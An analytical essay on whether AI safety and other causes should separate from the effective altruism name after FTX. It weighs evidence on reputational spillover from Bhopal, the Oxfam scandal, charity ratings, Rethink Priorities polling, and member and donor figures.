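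Tirole's account also suggests that blame should spread most easily to organisations whose work outsiders can't check. A charity can count the bed nets it hands out, but an AI safety research group has much less to show outsiders, so they are more likely to judge it by its associates.

The best measurements come from the US chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They measured how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all, changed in the five days after each accident.

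Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, it cut them by about 1.1%. From 1990, after the industry had set up a joint programme called Responsible Care, the loss was negligible.

Barnett and King also measured the responsible firms' losses, which allows a rough comparison with the 51% threshold. Over the two decades, an average accident reduced the responsible firm's share price by about 1.4% and those of other firms in its industry by 0.15%, about a tenth as much. If an employee died, the responsible firm lost a further 2.6% and the others a further 0.83%, nearly a third as much. After Bhopal, other firms lost 1.1%, not far below the 1.4% average for responsible firms.

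Share prices aren't the same as reputation, and part of the loss may have come from investors who expected stricter regulation. Still, the figures suggest that the proportion of blame that spreads to others is normally well under half but can be much higher after a disaster. If FTX affected effective altruism as Bhopal affected the chemical industry, later, smaller scandals in one cause could harm the others more than they would have before 2022.

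Responsible Care reduced the spillover without distancing the firms from one another. Accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry than before, but members got no more protection than non-members when another company had an accident. Barnett and King think the programme worked by giving people information. Companies held thousands of plant tours, told local officials about the risks and helped one another respond quickly to accidents. Better conduct probably wasn't the reason, since earlier studies had found that members didn't cut pollution any faster than non-members.

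A new name may do little to protect an AI safety organisation from blame for the next effective altruism scandal. The organisation would be better protected if journalists, officials and donors already knew who ran it, who funded it and what it did.

Evidence from charities fits this fairly well. *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities* (Grant and Potoski, 2013) used data on 3,120 American charities from 1993 to 2008. The website Charity Navigator gives charities up to four stars, and each charity's page also lists similar charities and their stars. Because the ratings came from public tax forms, Grant and Potoski could calculate the stars that unrated charities would have received. Donations to a charity rose and fell with the average rating of its peers in the same state and field, by about 3.6% per star, but only where Charity Navigator had published the ratings.

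The unrated charities also had peers doing similar work, but donors seem to have connected them only after a website listed them on the same page. The effective altruism name also groups organisations that donors would not otherwise have compared, such as a malaria charity and an AI research group.

Donors can also react to a scandal by giving to a rival instead. Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, compared mission statements to find charities similar to those that had suffered a burst of bad press. Donations to the similar charities went up. So an organisation might even gain from a scandal at another in its field if the two don't share a label.

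### The Oxfam scandal

The nearest charitable equivalent to FTX is probably Oxfam's February 2018 scandal over sexual exploitation in Haiti. According to *What Oxfam cancellations tell us about donor motivation* (2018), about 7,000 donors cancelled in the UK, which cost Oxfam 3.5% of its income there, and 1,700 cancelled in the Netherlands, only 0.5% of Dutch donors. That early count was too low, at least for Britain. By July, Oxfam GB had lost as many regular givers in six months as it would normally lose in a year, according to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018). Oxfam GB's director of fundraising said the charity had wrongly assumed in March that everyone who would react had already done so.

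Other charities suffered much less. UK Fundraising's *Public trust falls in overseas aid & development charities, nfpSynergy figures show* (2018) reports that between surveys taken before and after the news, trust in overseas aid charities fell from 40% to 36%, and trust in charities overall from 60% to 54%. But trust in most individual fields held steady when people were asked about them separately. The researchers thought aid charities might have had less trust to lose because people already trusted them less than many other kinds of charity.

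In Australia the effect was smaller still. Wood (2018), in *Has the Haiti scandal caused a collapse in trust in Australian NGOs?*, surveyed over 1,000 people about aid charities in 2017, a few months before the scandal, and asked another 500 the same question just after its height. Average trust fell by a fifth of a point on a scale from zero to ten, which could easily have been chance. Wood also wondered whether people had failed to connect Oxfam with aid charities in general, so he asked a further 500 a version of the question that named Oxfam as an example. Their answers weren't significantly different from the answers to the general question that month. They were significantly lower than the 2017 answers, but Wood was unsure what to make of a comparison between two different questions.

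Surveys that ask about a scandal directly can show far more damage. Charity Times' *Over half of donors feel ‘negatively’ about the charity sector post-Oxfam scandal* reports that more than 60% of respondents held negative views of the sector after the allegations, and over a third were less inclined to give to charity at all. People who have just answered a question about a scandal may well say they will give less. Wood's design is more convincing because he asked about trust in the same words before and after.

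Some of what looked like spillover was the exposure of other organisations' own misconduct. Clarke's *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal* describes a scandal that quickly spread from Oxfam to other large aid organisations. It spread partly because those organisations had abuse cases of their own. Once journalists start looking at a field, they may find real misconduct elsewhere in it. A separate name does not, and should not, protect an organisation from that scrutiny.

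The Oxfam figures suggest that little blame spreads between charities with different names, and even less between charities in different fields. This favours separation, because malaria, farm animals and AI safety are very different fields. But cancer charities and aid charities had never shared a name. Causes that separate after a scandal have a public history together, and they may still share donors and staff. The share of blame that spreads between them is probably higher than it was between Oxfam and other charities, though it could still be below 51%.

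### Scoring an institution one cause at a time

People who agree on all these numbers can still misjudge an institution if they count its effects on only one cause. Suppose the single brand of 10,000 people discussed earlier contains four equal causes, each producing about 14,700 units a year. Someone proposes a new AI safety fellowship under the shared name. It would raise AI safety's output by 5% but cause one extra scandal every ten years.

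A funder who cares about AI safety calculates that the cause gains about 400 units a year from the fellowship, even after its own losses from the extra scandals, so the fellowship looks worth funding. But the other three causes lose about 325 units each, which leaves the movement as a whole about 580 units worse off. The funder's calculation is correct for AI safety but leaves out the other causes, which bear three-quarters of the losses from the scandals.

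The FTX Future Fund is a real example of the same problem. In the summer of 2022, it looked like an excellent funder of AI safety. An AI safety group deciding whether to take its money had good reason to consider the risk to itself, but no particular reason to ask a malaria charity how it felt about depending on Bankman-Fried's reputation.

Grant and Potoski describe the incentive behind this: the whole group benefits from a good collective reputation, but each member pays for its own good behaviour. Each member therefore tends to spend too little on things like checking donors or training trustees. Chemical companies felt the effects of a shared reputation directly after Bhopal, when, according to Barnett and King, insurers became reluctant to cover any operation that involved chemicals, including those that posed no hazard to the public.

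One proposal on the EA Forum after the collapse was that donors and grantmakers should report community building separately from front-line work and publish numerical targets for it. That would show how much money the movement spends on itself, but not who bears the risk. To show who bears it, a funder would have to estimate how much a project changes the chance of a scandal and how many people under the same name would suffer from one. The estimate would be very rough, but leaving it out amounts to assuming the project poses no risk to other causes. The funder should also count any help the project gives other causes, such as introducing them to future staff.

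A donor to several causes, as Open Philanthropy was in 2022, has the best reason to consider how a shared name affects all of them, because it suffers the losses as well as enjoying the gains. A donor that funds only AI safety can ignore the effect on farm animal charities without setting back its own goals.

Even a complete account of the causes would leave out the customers FTX defrauded. The person who proposed the separate reporting thought FTX might never have existed without effective altruism's institutions, and saw an over 10% chance that community building had done more harm than good.

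## What do outsiders think of the name and of the causes under it?

A shared name can spread blame from one cause to another only among people who know the name, and few Americans have heard of "effective altruism". Many more have heard of FTX, but most of them don't associate it with a charity movement. The few who know about both seem to like effective altruism less than people who know only about the movement.

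Nearly all the evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works on several of the movement's causes. Open Philanthropy paid for some of the polling. Neither is neutral, but Rethink Priorities publishes its methods and the wording of its questions, and some of its results must have disappointed people in the movement.

### The first months after the collapse

Rethink Priorities surveyed university students from November 2022 to February 2023, when FTX was constantly in the news. It asked them what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. Of the 233 who had heard of effective altruism, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, according to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a mid-2023 forum post that collects several surveys.

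A commenter objected that these questions would miss much of the damage. A student who first heard of effective altruism in a philosophy class in 2020, and had thought less of it since November, could answer both without mentioning FTX. The commenter would have preferred to ask students what concerns, if any, they had about effective altruism. That seems right, so 5.6% is best read as a minimum. But the open questions at least didn't prompt anyone to think of FTX, whereas asking donors directly about the Oxfam scandal brought it to mind.

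CEA got a similar impression from the people who run university groups. In May 2023 it asked some of them how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they hadn't seen any effect, though one thought that might change in the autumn.

Organisers can easily overestimate how common a reaction is. If 5.6% of students who know of effective altruism bring up FTX, an organiser who talks to 40 such students has about a 90% chance of meeting at least one who does.

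Rethink Priorities also surveyed the American public before and after the collapse. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes its survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, seven months before FTX failed. In the later surveys, people who knew of effective altruism still mostly liked it, and may have liked it slightly more than before. About 99% of them did not mention FTX.

Those who also knew about FTX had a much lower opinion of the movement (Cohen's d = −1.5). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.5 means that roughly 86% of the time, a random person who knew only about effective altruism would rate it higher than a random person who knew about both. That would be a very large effect, but the estimate is highly uncertain because hardly anyone in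 the sample knew about both.

### How many people really know the name?

The most detailed evidence comes from Pulse, a large survey of US adults that Rethink Priorities ran in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 round ran from February to April and had about 5,600 respondents. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) adjusts the results to match the adult population by age, sex, income, race, education, region and political party.

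People taking surveys often claim to recognise things they have never heard of, so Rethink Priorities included some invented terms in its list. About 8% of respondents said they had heard of one of these, "globally neutral advocacy". The share who said they had heard of effective altruism, 12%, is therefore not much higher than the share who would claim to recognise any worthy-sounding phrase.

| Name | Share of US adults who said they had heard of it, 2025 |
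|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| FTX | 16% |
| Effective altruism | 12% |
| "Globally neutral advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Longtermism | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| 80,000 Hours | about 1% |

Rethink Priorities then asked everyone who claimed to know effective altruism whether they had at least a basic understanding of it. Those who said yes had to explain it in their own words. Researchers judged each answer by two standards:

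- An answer met the stringent standard if it clearly referred to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or careers, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement.
- An answer met the permissive standard if it at least alluded to the core ideas. Everyone who met the stringent standard also met this one.

Copied definitions didn't count. In the 2024 round, a trained researcher and an AI model, Claude Sonnet, both assessed the answers, and the team reviewed any on which the two disagreed.

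These checks reduced the 12% to 1–2% on the permissive standard and about 1% on the stringent one. MacAskill scored no higher than an invented person.

Pulse's checks probably lead it to undercount vague bad impressions. Someone who remembers only that "effective altruism" appeared in a story about a fraud might say they don't really understand the term, and would then not be asked to explain it. Even so, the number of people who can say anything specific about effective altruism is clearly tiny.

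FTX also doesn't seem to have made the movement famous. *Pulse 2024*, the forum summary of the earlier round, found no reliable rise in awareness since the collapse. Its figures are well below those from April 2022, when Rethink Priorities estimated awareness at 6.7% on a permissive standard and 2.6% on a stringent one. Americans are unlikely to have forgotten the name during its most public scandal, so stricter screening or coding seems a better explanation for most of that drop. By 2025 people were starting to forget the scandal too, with claimed awareness of FTX down three percentage points since the summer of 2024 and awareness of Bankman-Fried down two.

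### The gap between 4.4 and 5.6

Among people who really knew of effective altruism in 2025, 65% to 70% had a positive view and 20% to 28% a negative one. But those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower. Under the stringent standard for who counted as knowing of effective altruism, their average rating was 4.4, against 5.6 for those who hadn't heard of FTX. If knowing about FTX made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about eight times in a thousand. Under the permissive standard, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5.

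These averages come from very few people. The 2025 report gives only percentages, but in a comment on the 2024 results, the researchers said that 39 respondents met the stringent standard and another 34 met only the permissive one, for a total of 73 out of 4,890. If the proportions were the same in 2025, a sample of 5,600 would contain about 45 people who met the stringent standard and 84 who met the permissive one. The comparison of 4.4 with 5.6 therefore uses only about 45 people, divided between those who had and hadn't heard of FTX. The permissive comparison includes the same 45, so it adds less support than it seems to.

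A rough estimate, worked backwards from the reported probability, is that the true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 2.1 points. There is probably a difference, but it could be slight or very large.

Even a precisely measured gap wouldn't show that news of FTX had lowered anyone's opinion. Jamie Elsey, who wrote the report, told another forum user that, under the permissive standard, most people with a negative view of effective altruism had heard of FTX. But he warned against concluding that people who liked effective altruism would change their minds if they learned about FTX. For some critics, FTX may have been the main or only way they had come across the movement, so they would have had no better opinion to lose. Without the fraud, Pulse would have counted them among those unaware of effective altruism.

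The coding rules make this problem worse. Anyone who connected effective altruism with FTX met the stringent standard, even if they knew nothing else about the movement. In the 2024 round, nine people mentioned FTX in their explanations. All nine had a negative view, and they made up more than half of the critics who met the stringent standard. Of the other 30 people who met it, roughly two-thirds were positive and a fifth negative, compared with the 51% and 38% that Rethink Priorities reported for all 39.

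One reader of those results concluded that people like effective altruism less the more they know about it, because people who met only a looser standard liked it more. The researchers pointed out that the standards measure how sure they are that someone has encountered the movement, not how well that person understands it. Someone who wrote a specific but completely wrong description could still meet the stringent standard.

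Causation could also run the other way. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 round, suggests that some critics may already have disliked effective altruism and welcomed a concrete example. People who follow technology or financial news are also more likely to have heard of FTX and may have other reasons to be wary of the movement.

Those nine people still matter because they show what a damaged name looks like from outside. When asked what effective altruism is, they thought of a fraud. But they were about one in 540 of the people surveyed.

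### How people react to the idea

At the end of the survey, Rethink Priorities showed people who hadn't heard of effective altruism a short description that gave the movement's basic idea and listed its main causes, including AI. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively.

The introduction is very favorable, and few people object to doing good effectively. These figures show that the basic idea doesn't put people off, but they are weak evidence of how someone would react to hearing about the movement from a news story.

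The share of people who liked the description fell slightly from 64% in 2024, mostly because people moved to neutral. The fall was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. By 2025, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans liked the description. FTX can't easily explain the fall, since these people didn't know of the movement and the description didn't mention the fraud.

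In 2024, Rethink Priorities also asked about individual causes without presenting them as parts of effective altruism. Some respondents rated the importance of ten causes, and others rated their support for donations to each one. Cancer research and mental health ranked highest on both measures. Global health ranked in the middle for importance, while pandemic preparedness, AI risk and farm animal welfare were in the bottom half. About 69% of adults would support donations to cancer research more strongly than donations to global health.

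People rated nearly every cause much closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important", so a low ranking didn't mean hostility. Democrats rated the importance of climate change 8.7 on average and Republicans 5.8, but the two parties differed little on AI risk. They differed more on global health and farm animals, so AI safety might have more to lose than those causes from a name that one party dislikes. However, ratings of a cause aren't directly comparable to reactions to a description of a movement.

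The Pulse samples have weaknesses that no adjustment can fully remove. People in the 2024 round had volunteered for online survey panels, and only 4,890 of the 8,034 who started remained after checks for inattention, bots and fraud. Respondents didn't know the subject in advance, which reduces one source of bias. But an estimate of 1% could change a lot if the panel happened to include an unusual cluster of people who knew the movement. The 2025 round appears to be the latest that Rethink Priorities has published on the effective altruism name.

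### Do people like the causes better under other names?

Members of the movement had argued for years about whether to present their work as effective altruism, longtermism or a specific cause such as AI safety. They had almost no data, so in 2024 Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies.

Rethink Priorities showed about 1,400 US adults short descriptions of eight causes, without naming the causes. It had written a moderate and a more controversial description of each, and showed each person one of the two at random. The moderate description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the more controversial one mentioned human extinction.

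People generally preferred the moderate versions. The difference was large for farm animal welfare but very small for climate change and pandemic preparedness, even though the controversial version of pandemic preparedness also mentioned the destruction of humanity. The moderate version of farm animal welfare promised to reduce suffering in factory farms and promote alternatives, while the controversial one proposed to end factory farming and campaign against eating animal products. These versions differ in their aims as well as their wording, so an animal charity couldn't win the extra support just by changing how it describes its work.

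In another pilot, Rethink Priorities randomly assigned about 2,100 US adults to see only the names of ideas, only their descriptions, or both. Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people were neutral about a phrase they didn't understand. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" did well as names because people could guess what they meant. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" also did well. All three groups disliked longtermism, and it was the most common choice when people had to pick a least favourite. A new name wouldn't help much, because people also disliked the description, which referred to a future hundreds or thousands of years away.

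About 1,200 UK adults saw the names and descriptions of several causes and ideas, and their responses are the closest comparison to the choice facing AI safety groups. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction best, with effective altruism, effective giving and action on climate change only slightly behind. Longtermism was far less popular, and Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would choose effective giving over longtermism.

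Rethink Priorities had opened six questions about these results on the prediction market Manifold, and the forecasts were right on only two. Traders wrongly expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety. Confident opinions about which names appeal to the public probably deserve some suspicion.

The pilots give AI safety groups a modest reason to use their own name and a much stronger one to avoid calling their work longtermism. They don't suggest that ordinary people find "effective altruism" repellent. Rethink Priorities cautioned against relying on the results until larger studies had replicated them, since samples of this size could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and other descriptions might have changed the ranking.

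### Liking, joining and voting

A movement recruits from a small minority, so a name's average popularity may matter very little. Suppose one name has a high average rating but only one person in 10,000 wants to build a career around it, while another has a lower rating but attracts one person in 2,000. The less popular name would attract five times as many recruits. A survey of 1,200 people would be unlikely to find one recruit for either name.

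In the British pilot, people liked pandemic preparedness about as much as AI safety, but far fewer wanted to learn more about it. Rethink Priorities suggests that they may have felt they already knew enough after Covid-19.

Favorable ratings of a cause are also a weak guide to policy. Someone can approve of AI safety and still oppose a particular law, or care much more about rent. Officials choosing between bills also want to know who will write to them, fund their opponents or vote on the issue, which a rating of an abstract idea doesn't measure.

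In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring political motivation. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity).

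In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high score. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did a little better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who placed it fourth.

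The method only ranks messages against one another, so the existential risk messages could come last even if people liked them and found them persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower the average, as happened with mental health. Saying that a message would make you sign a petition is also much easier than signing one. Trippenbach and colleagues think these messages came last because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. Both explanations are plausible, but the test didn't examine them.

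This could be consistent with the British pilot, where catastrophic risk did well, because people can sincerely want someone to prevent catastrophes and still be more willing to contact a politician about their children or their job. If that explains the difference, an AI safety organisation that drops the effective altruism name but keeps talking mainly about extinction may have changed the less important part of its message, at least for a mass audience.

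### Polling since the attacks of 2026

These surveys all predate September 2026, when Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Far more people may have heard of it since, many of them from its opponents. No pollster appears to have published newer figures on the name.

Forlini cites a newer *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

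So worry about AI was clearly still common after the attacks. It's harder to say whether it had grown, because Trippenbach and colleagues had found polls from before the attacks in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and different wording could account for much of the difference from later polls. These numbers are also consistent with the message test, since many people can worry about extinction when a pollster raises it and still respond more strongly to a message about jobs.

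### The people who know the name best

The general public matters less to most AI safety organisations than the machine-learning researchers they want to hire, the policy staff they want to persuade and the technology workers they want to raise money from. Many people in those groups have probably heard of both effective altruism and FTX. Rethink Priorities thinks young people in Silicon Valley are much more likely than average to know of effective altruism, and its work at elite US universities suggests that awareness there could average over 10%.

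That changes how much the gap between 4.4 and 5.6 matters. Among the general public, it affects so few people that an AI safety group could reasonably ignore it. If a similar gap exists among the staff of a congressional committee, and most of them know about both FTX and the movement, it could affect most of the group's meetings there. But the Pulse result came from about 45 ordinary adults, and there's no good reason to assume specialists would react the same way. They might know enough to distinguish an AI research group from Bankman-Fried, but if he had funded the group, they might know that too.

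A bigger national survey wouldn't solve this. If one adult in 5,000 were a machine-learning researcher, a sample the size of the 2025 Pulse survey would include about one. Rethink Priorities surveyed some more educated and better-informed Americans in February and March 2023, but that population was still much broader than the one an AI safety group needs to impress.

What people say about these groups is mostly anecdote. The 2023 forum post reports hearing that FTX had spooked people in policy more than others, and calls this plausible. Bankman-Fried had spent heavily on political contributions, which gave people in Washington their own reasons to remember him. But Ben, one of the post's writers, guessed that effective altruists working in policy also overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. He and his co-writers expected people to object more often to the movement's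 links with the technology industry, or to earning to give, than to FTX.

When a commenter asked why anyone should care what ordinary Americans think of effective altruism, the Pulse researchers replied that elites absorb some of the public's views, and that broad opposition can block a policy even when elites support it. These are good reasons to continue the national surveys, but they can't replace a survey of specialists.

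An AI safety group could learn much more about its own choice of name from a targeted survey. For example, researchers could randomly assign machine-learning engineers to see a job advertisement with or without a line connecting the employer to effective altruism, then compare how many in each group say they would apply. Random assignment would avoid most of the problems with the Pulse comparison, because the two groups would be alike apart from what they had read.

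In 2023 a reader asked whether anyone planned to study machine-learning researchers, academics or the Bay Area technology scene. One of the post's writers knew of no plans, but had heard several theories about how AI safety projects should present themselves to the AI community and wanted those theories to be based on more data. Rethink Priorities was asked in 2024 about surveying people in technology, policy and animal welfare, and said it would be happy to do so if someone paid.

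## How did members and donors react, and did every cause suffer?

Unlike most Americans, members of the effective altruism movement knew who Sam Bankman-Fried was. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports how the bankruptcy changed their view of the movement. It surveyed 1,312 members in December 2022, about a month after the bankruptcy. CEA collaborated on the survey and was one of the organisations it asked about.

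Members were more concerned about the movement's organisations than about its principles. About 58% agreed that the crisis had made them concerned about central organisations such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and 48% had concerns about those organisations' leaders. Only 25% had concerns about the principles of effective altruism. Nearly a third (31%) had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, other than those who had worked at FTX or Alameda.

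The survey also found that 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. This answer matters most for a shared name, which helps a movement only if its members are willing to use it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, the forum post that summarised the survey six months later, did not include this figure.

Members who prioritised global poverty and mental health were more worried than those who prioritised AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. They were also more likely to want big changes and to stop associating with the movement. So the crisis seems to have bothered people least in the causes FTX had funded. Part of this gap probably predates the collapse, since members who favour long-term causes have tended to be happier with the community. Rethink Priorities found no significant difference between groups in how far their satisfaction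 fell.

### Is half a point a big drop?

Members also rated their satisfaction with the community out of 10 and recalled their satisfaction at the start of November. Their average rating was 0.54 points lower than the average they recalled. The forum summary put the fall at 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5, and concluded that FTX hadn't affected attitudes to effective altruism very much overall.

Several commenters thought this was far too relaxed. One had only ever seen results between about 7 and 9.5 on this kind of scale, because people who would rate a community 3 out of 10 have probably left it. A fall of half a point to a point is 20% to 40% of that range.

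A reply in the same thread gave the individual changes for the 951 people who had rated both dates. Satisfaction fell for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two-thirds of those who became less satisfied dropped by one point, and about a tenth dropped by three or more. The reply estimated that about 69% would have said they were more satisfied before FTX failed if they had been forced to choose. That corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.7, around half the very uncertain gap in the public surveys.

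Four in ten members became less satisfied within a few weeks, which is a serious loss for a community that people join by choice. But more than half reported no change.

People's memories of how they used to feel aren't very reliable. A year later, Rethink Priorities asked some of the same members to recall their satisfaction just after the collapse. Their recalled scores averaged 6.9, but the scores they gave at the time had averaged 7.4. That error is about as large as the disputed fall in satisfaction. Remembering the previous month is easier, though, and other evidence of a fall doesn't rely on memory. Rethink Priorities had opened its regular survey of the community before FTX failed, and people who answered after the collapse were less satisfied than those who answered before it. This was true at every level of involvement, so the difference wasn't just due to the keenest members answering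 first.

The loss of trust in leaders alarmed many commenters more than the fall in satisfaction. One blamed the leaders' silence, and couldn't think of any major reform proposed in the six months since. Another didn't want the old trust back, because it had "bordered on hero worship". This commenter said forum users had been commenting on MacAskill's biceps when they should have been questioning him. If members had trusted their leaders too much before FTX, some of the loss of trust corrected that.

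### The people who stopped saying "EA"

Rethink Priorities surveyed the community again between December 2023 and January 2024 and published the results in March as *Updates on community health survey results*. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among everyone who had answered after the collapse in 2022. The forum summary's figure of 7.5 was higher, so the level depends on which respondents are counted. Only 398 people took part, and Rethink Priorities recruited them more narrowly than for its full surveys.

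About 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas and projects, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting effective altruism. Smaller shares had permanently stopped promoting it (6.3%), stopped going to its events (5.5%) or stopped donating to its projects (2.5%).

Most of these changes were rare among people whose satisfaction was above the middle of the scale, but dropping the name was common at every level of satisfaction. Rethink Priorities thought some people who were still fully committed had decided it was unwise to use the name while the press was so negative. That choice makes sense for each person, but if satisfied members stop using the name, the public hears it mainly from critics and from news stories about fraud, which gives members who still use it another reason to stop.

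The survey probably undercounts people who left. One commenter noticed that the number of middling and poor ratings had risen since 2022 but almost nobody gave a 1, and suspected that the unhappiest members had left and never saw the survey. Rethink Priorities replied that the sample was too small to draw much from a few low scores. It had already acknowledged that people who had dropped out were less likely to respond, though angry people might have been more likely to.

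By then, other complaints were more common than FTX. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important one, compared with 22% for the choice of causes, 20% for leadership and 19% for problems with diversity and inclusion. Many of these complaints predated the collapse. A researcher suggested that the scandal may have made members more willing to listen to them, because members had previously mostly assumed that the central organisations knew what they were doing.

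Satisfaction in the full surveys moved much less. The average was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in *EA Survey 2022* and 7.11 in 2024, and the difference between 2020 and 2024 isn't statistically significant. In 2024, people who had joined that year gave an average of 7.55, compared with 6.25 among those who had joined before 2010. New members may have replaced unhappy old ones, so the overall average doesn't show whether members who were unhappy after the collapse became satisfied again.

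### Pledges, donors and subscribers

Figures on what people did after the collapse look worse than what people told researchers. By October 2023, CEA's public dashboard, EA Funds and Giving What We Can had nearly a year of these figures.

| Measure | Before FTX failed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EA newsletter subscribers | Up 289 a month, June 2020 to November 2022 | Down 153 a month, December 2022 to September 2023 |
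| New 10% pledges at Giving What We Can | The 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Donors to EA Funds | More than a year earlier in every month since 2017 | About 10% fewer than a year earlier at the start of 2023, 20% fewer by September |
| Active logged-in users of the EA Forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Almost unchanged in the year to August 2023 |
| 80,000 Hours | Growing | Dips in several measures in early 2023, but no large overall fall |

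Visits to the movement's homepage nearly doubled in November 2022. Visits to its introductory page, where people go to learn more, fell to their lowest level since at least 2017. In early 2022, only one of the 19 most common Google searches related to effective altruism was clearly negative. By the summer of 2023, eight were, including "effective altruism cult".

A staff member at 80,000 Hours read the figures as a return to normal growth after an exceptional year. That fits the forum's figures, since it couldn't have kept more than doubling every year, but not those for the newsletter or EA Funds, which had grown steadily for years and then began to shrink.

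### How much of this was FTX's reputation?

The decline started when FTX failed, but several other changes began at the same time. Most obviously, the FTX money stopped. About a quarter of the Future Fund's spending had gone to the movement itself, and a group that can't pay for outreach will recruit fewer people even if nobody thinks less of it.

Lost outreach alone could explain why a newsletter went from gaining subscribers to losing them. Suppose 500 people joined each month before the collapse and 211 left, for a net gain of 289. If only 58 joined each month afterwards and 211 still left, the newsletter would lose 153 subscribers a month with no increase in cancellations. Only separate figures for people joining and leaving could show whether this happened, and the dashboard didn't give them.

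The year before had also been unusually good. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 with a large publicity campaign, and monthly visits to the movement's homepage rose from 10,000–20,000 to about 50,000 in October. Almost any result in 2023 would look bad compared with that autumn. The book may also have inflated the 2022 pledge figures, which would make the 70% fall look worse than it was. But it can't have raised the newsletter's average much, because that average goes back to mid-2020.

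More scandals followed in early 2023, when members argued about sexual misconduct by a prominent figure, an apology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an offensive old email, and the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a historic building in Oxford, as a conference venue. In March, TIME reported the early warnings about Bankman-Fried. A member who gave up on the movement in April 2023 could have done so for any or all of these reasons. Luke Freeman, quoted in a comment on the second survey, thought they had compounded one another, and that hostility to some of the movement's stranger ideas had been building before FTX failed.

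December 2022 is the best month for isolating the effect of FTX, because it came after the bankruptcy but before most of the later scandals. Many people give to charity in December, and in the previous five years EA Funds had on average 36% more donors that month than in November. In 2022 it had only 6% more, which is about 22% fewer donors than the usual pattern would predict. Ordinary donors didn't depend on FTX grants, and the publicity for the book should have brought in more of them. Some may have lost money when technology shares and cryptocurrency fell that year, but the number of donors had kept growing during the months of that slump before December. This is fairly good evidence that the scandal itself put some donors off.

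The amount donated to EA Funds is weaker evidence than the number of donors. Donations in the first nine months of 2023 were 23% below the same months of 2022 and 57% below 2021, so donations in that period of 2022 were already about 44% below 2021, before the fraud became public.

Public interest in AI should have helped counteract the damage from the collapse. ChatGPT came out within weeks of the bankruptcy, and in 2023 far more people became interested in a subject the movement had worked on for years. One forum user compared the movement to a company whose shares stay flat while the rest of its industry rises by a third. On this view, simply comparing the movement before and after the collapse understates the damage.

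The contrast between 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can is harder to explain. Neither has "effective altruism" in its name, and both belonged to Effective Ventures, yet 80,000 Hours held up while Giving What We Can lost most of its new pledges. Habryka had grouped 80,000 Hours with the EA Forum as badly affected, but 80,000 Hours' own figures don't really support that. 80,000 Hours had three full-time staff working on outreach, and it advertised. It also asks much less of people at first, since someone can read a career guide without joining anything. The 10% pledge is a large commitment that people may make only with encouragement from friends. If nearly half of those friends had stopped talking about effective altruism or using its name, fewer people would have signed even if strangers thought no worse of it.

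FTX's reputation seems to have driven away a significant number of the movement's donors and made its members quieter. It probably explains only part of the fall in pledges, and no one has produced a good estimate of how much.

### Did money for bed nets fall too?

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 forum post, drew on conversations with people who raised money for projects in Effective Ventures. By far the biggest effect they reported was that the FTX Foundation had stopped giving. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding movement-building, and a few others were deliberately giving more to make up the difference. The writer's best guess was that fundraising for specific causes had been "almost not impacted at all", and that fundraising for the community itself had suffered mildly to moderately.

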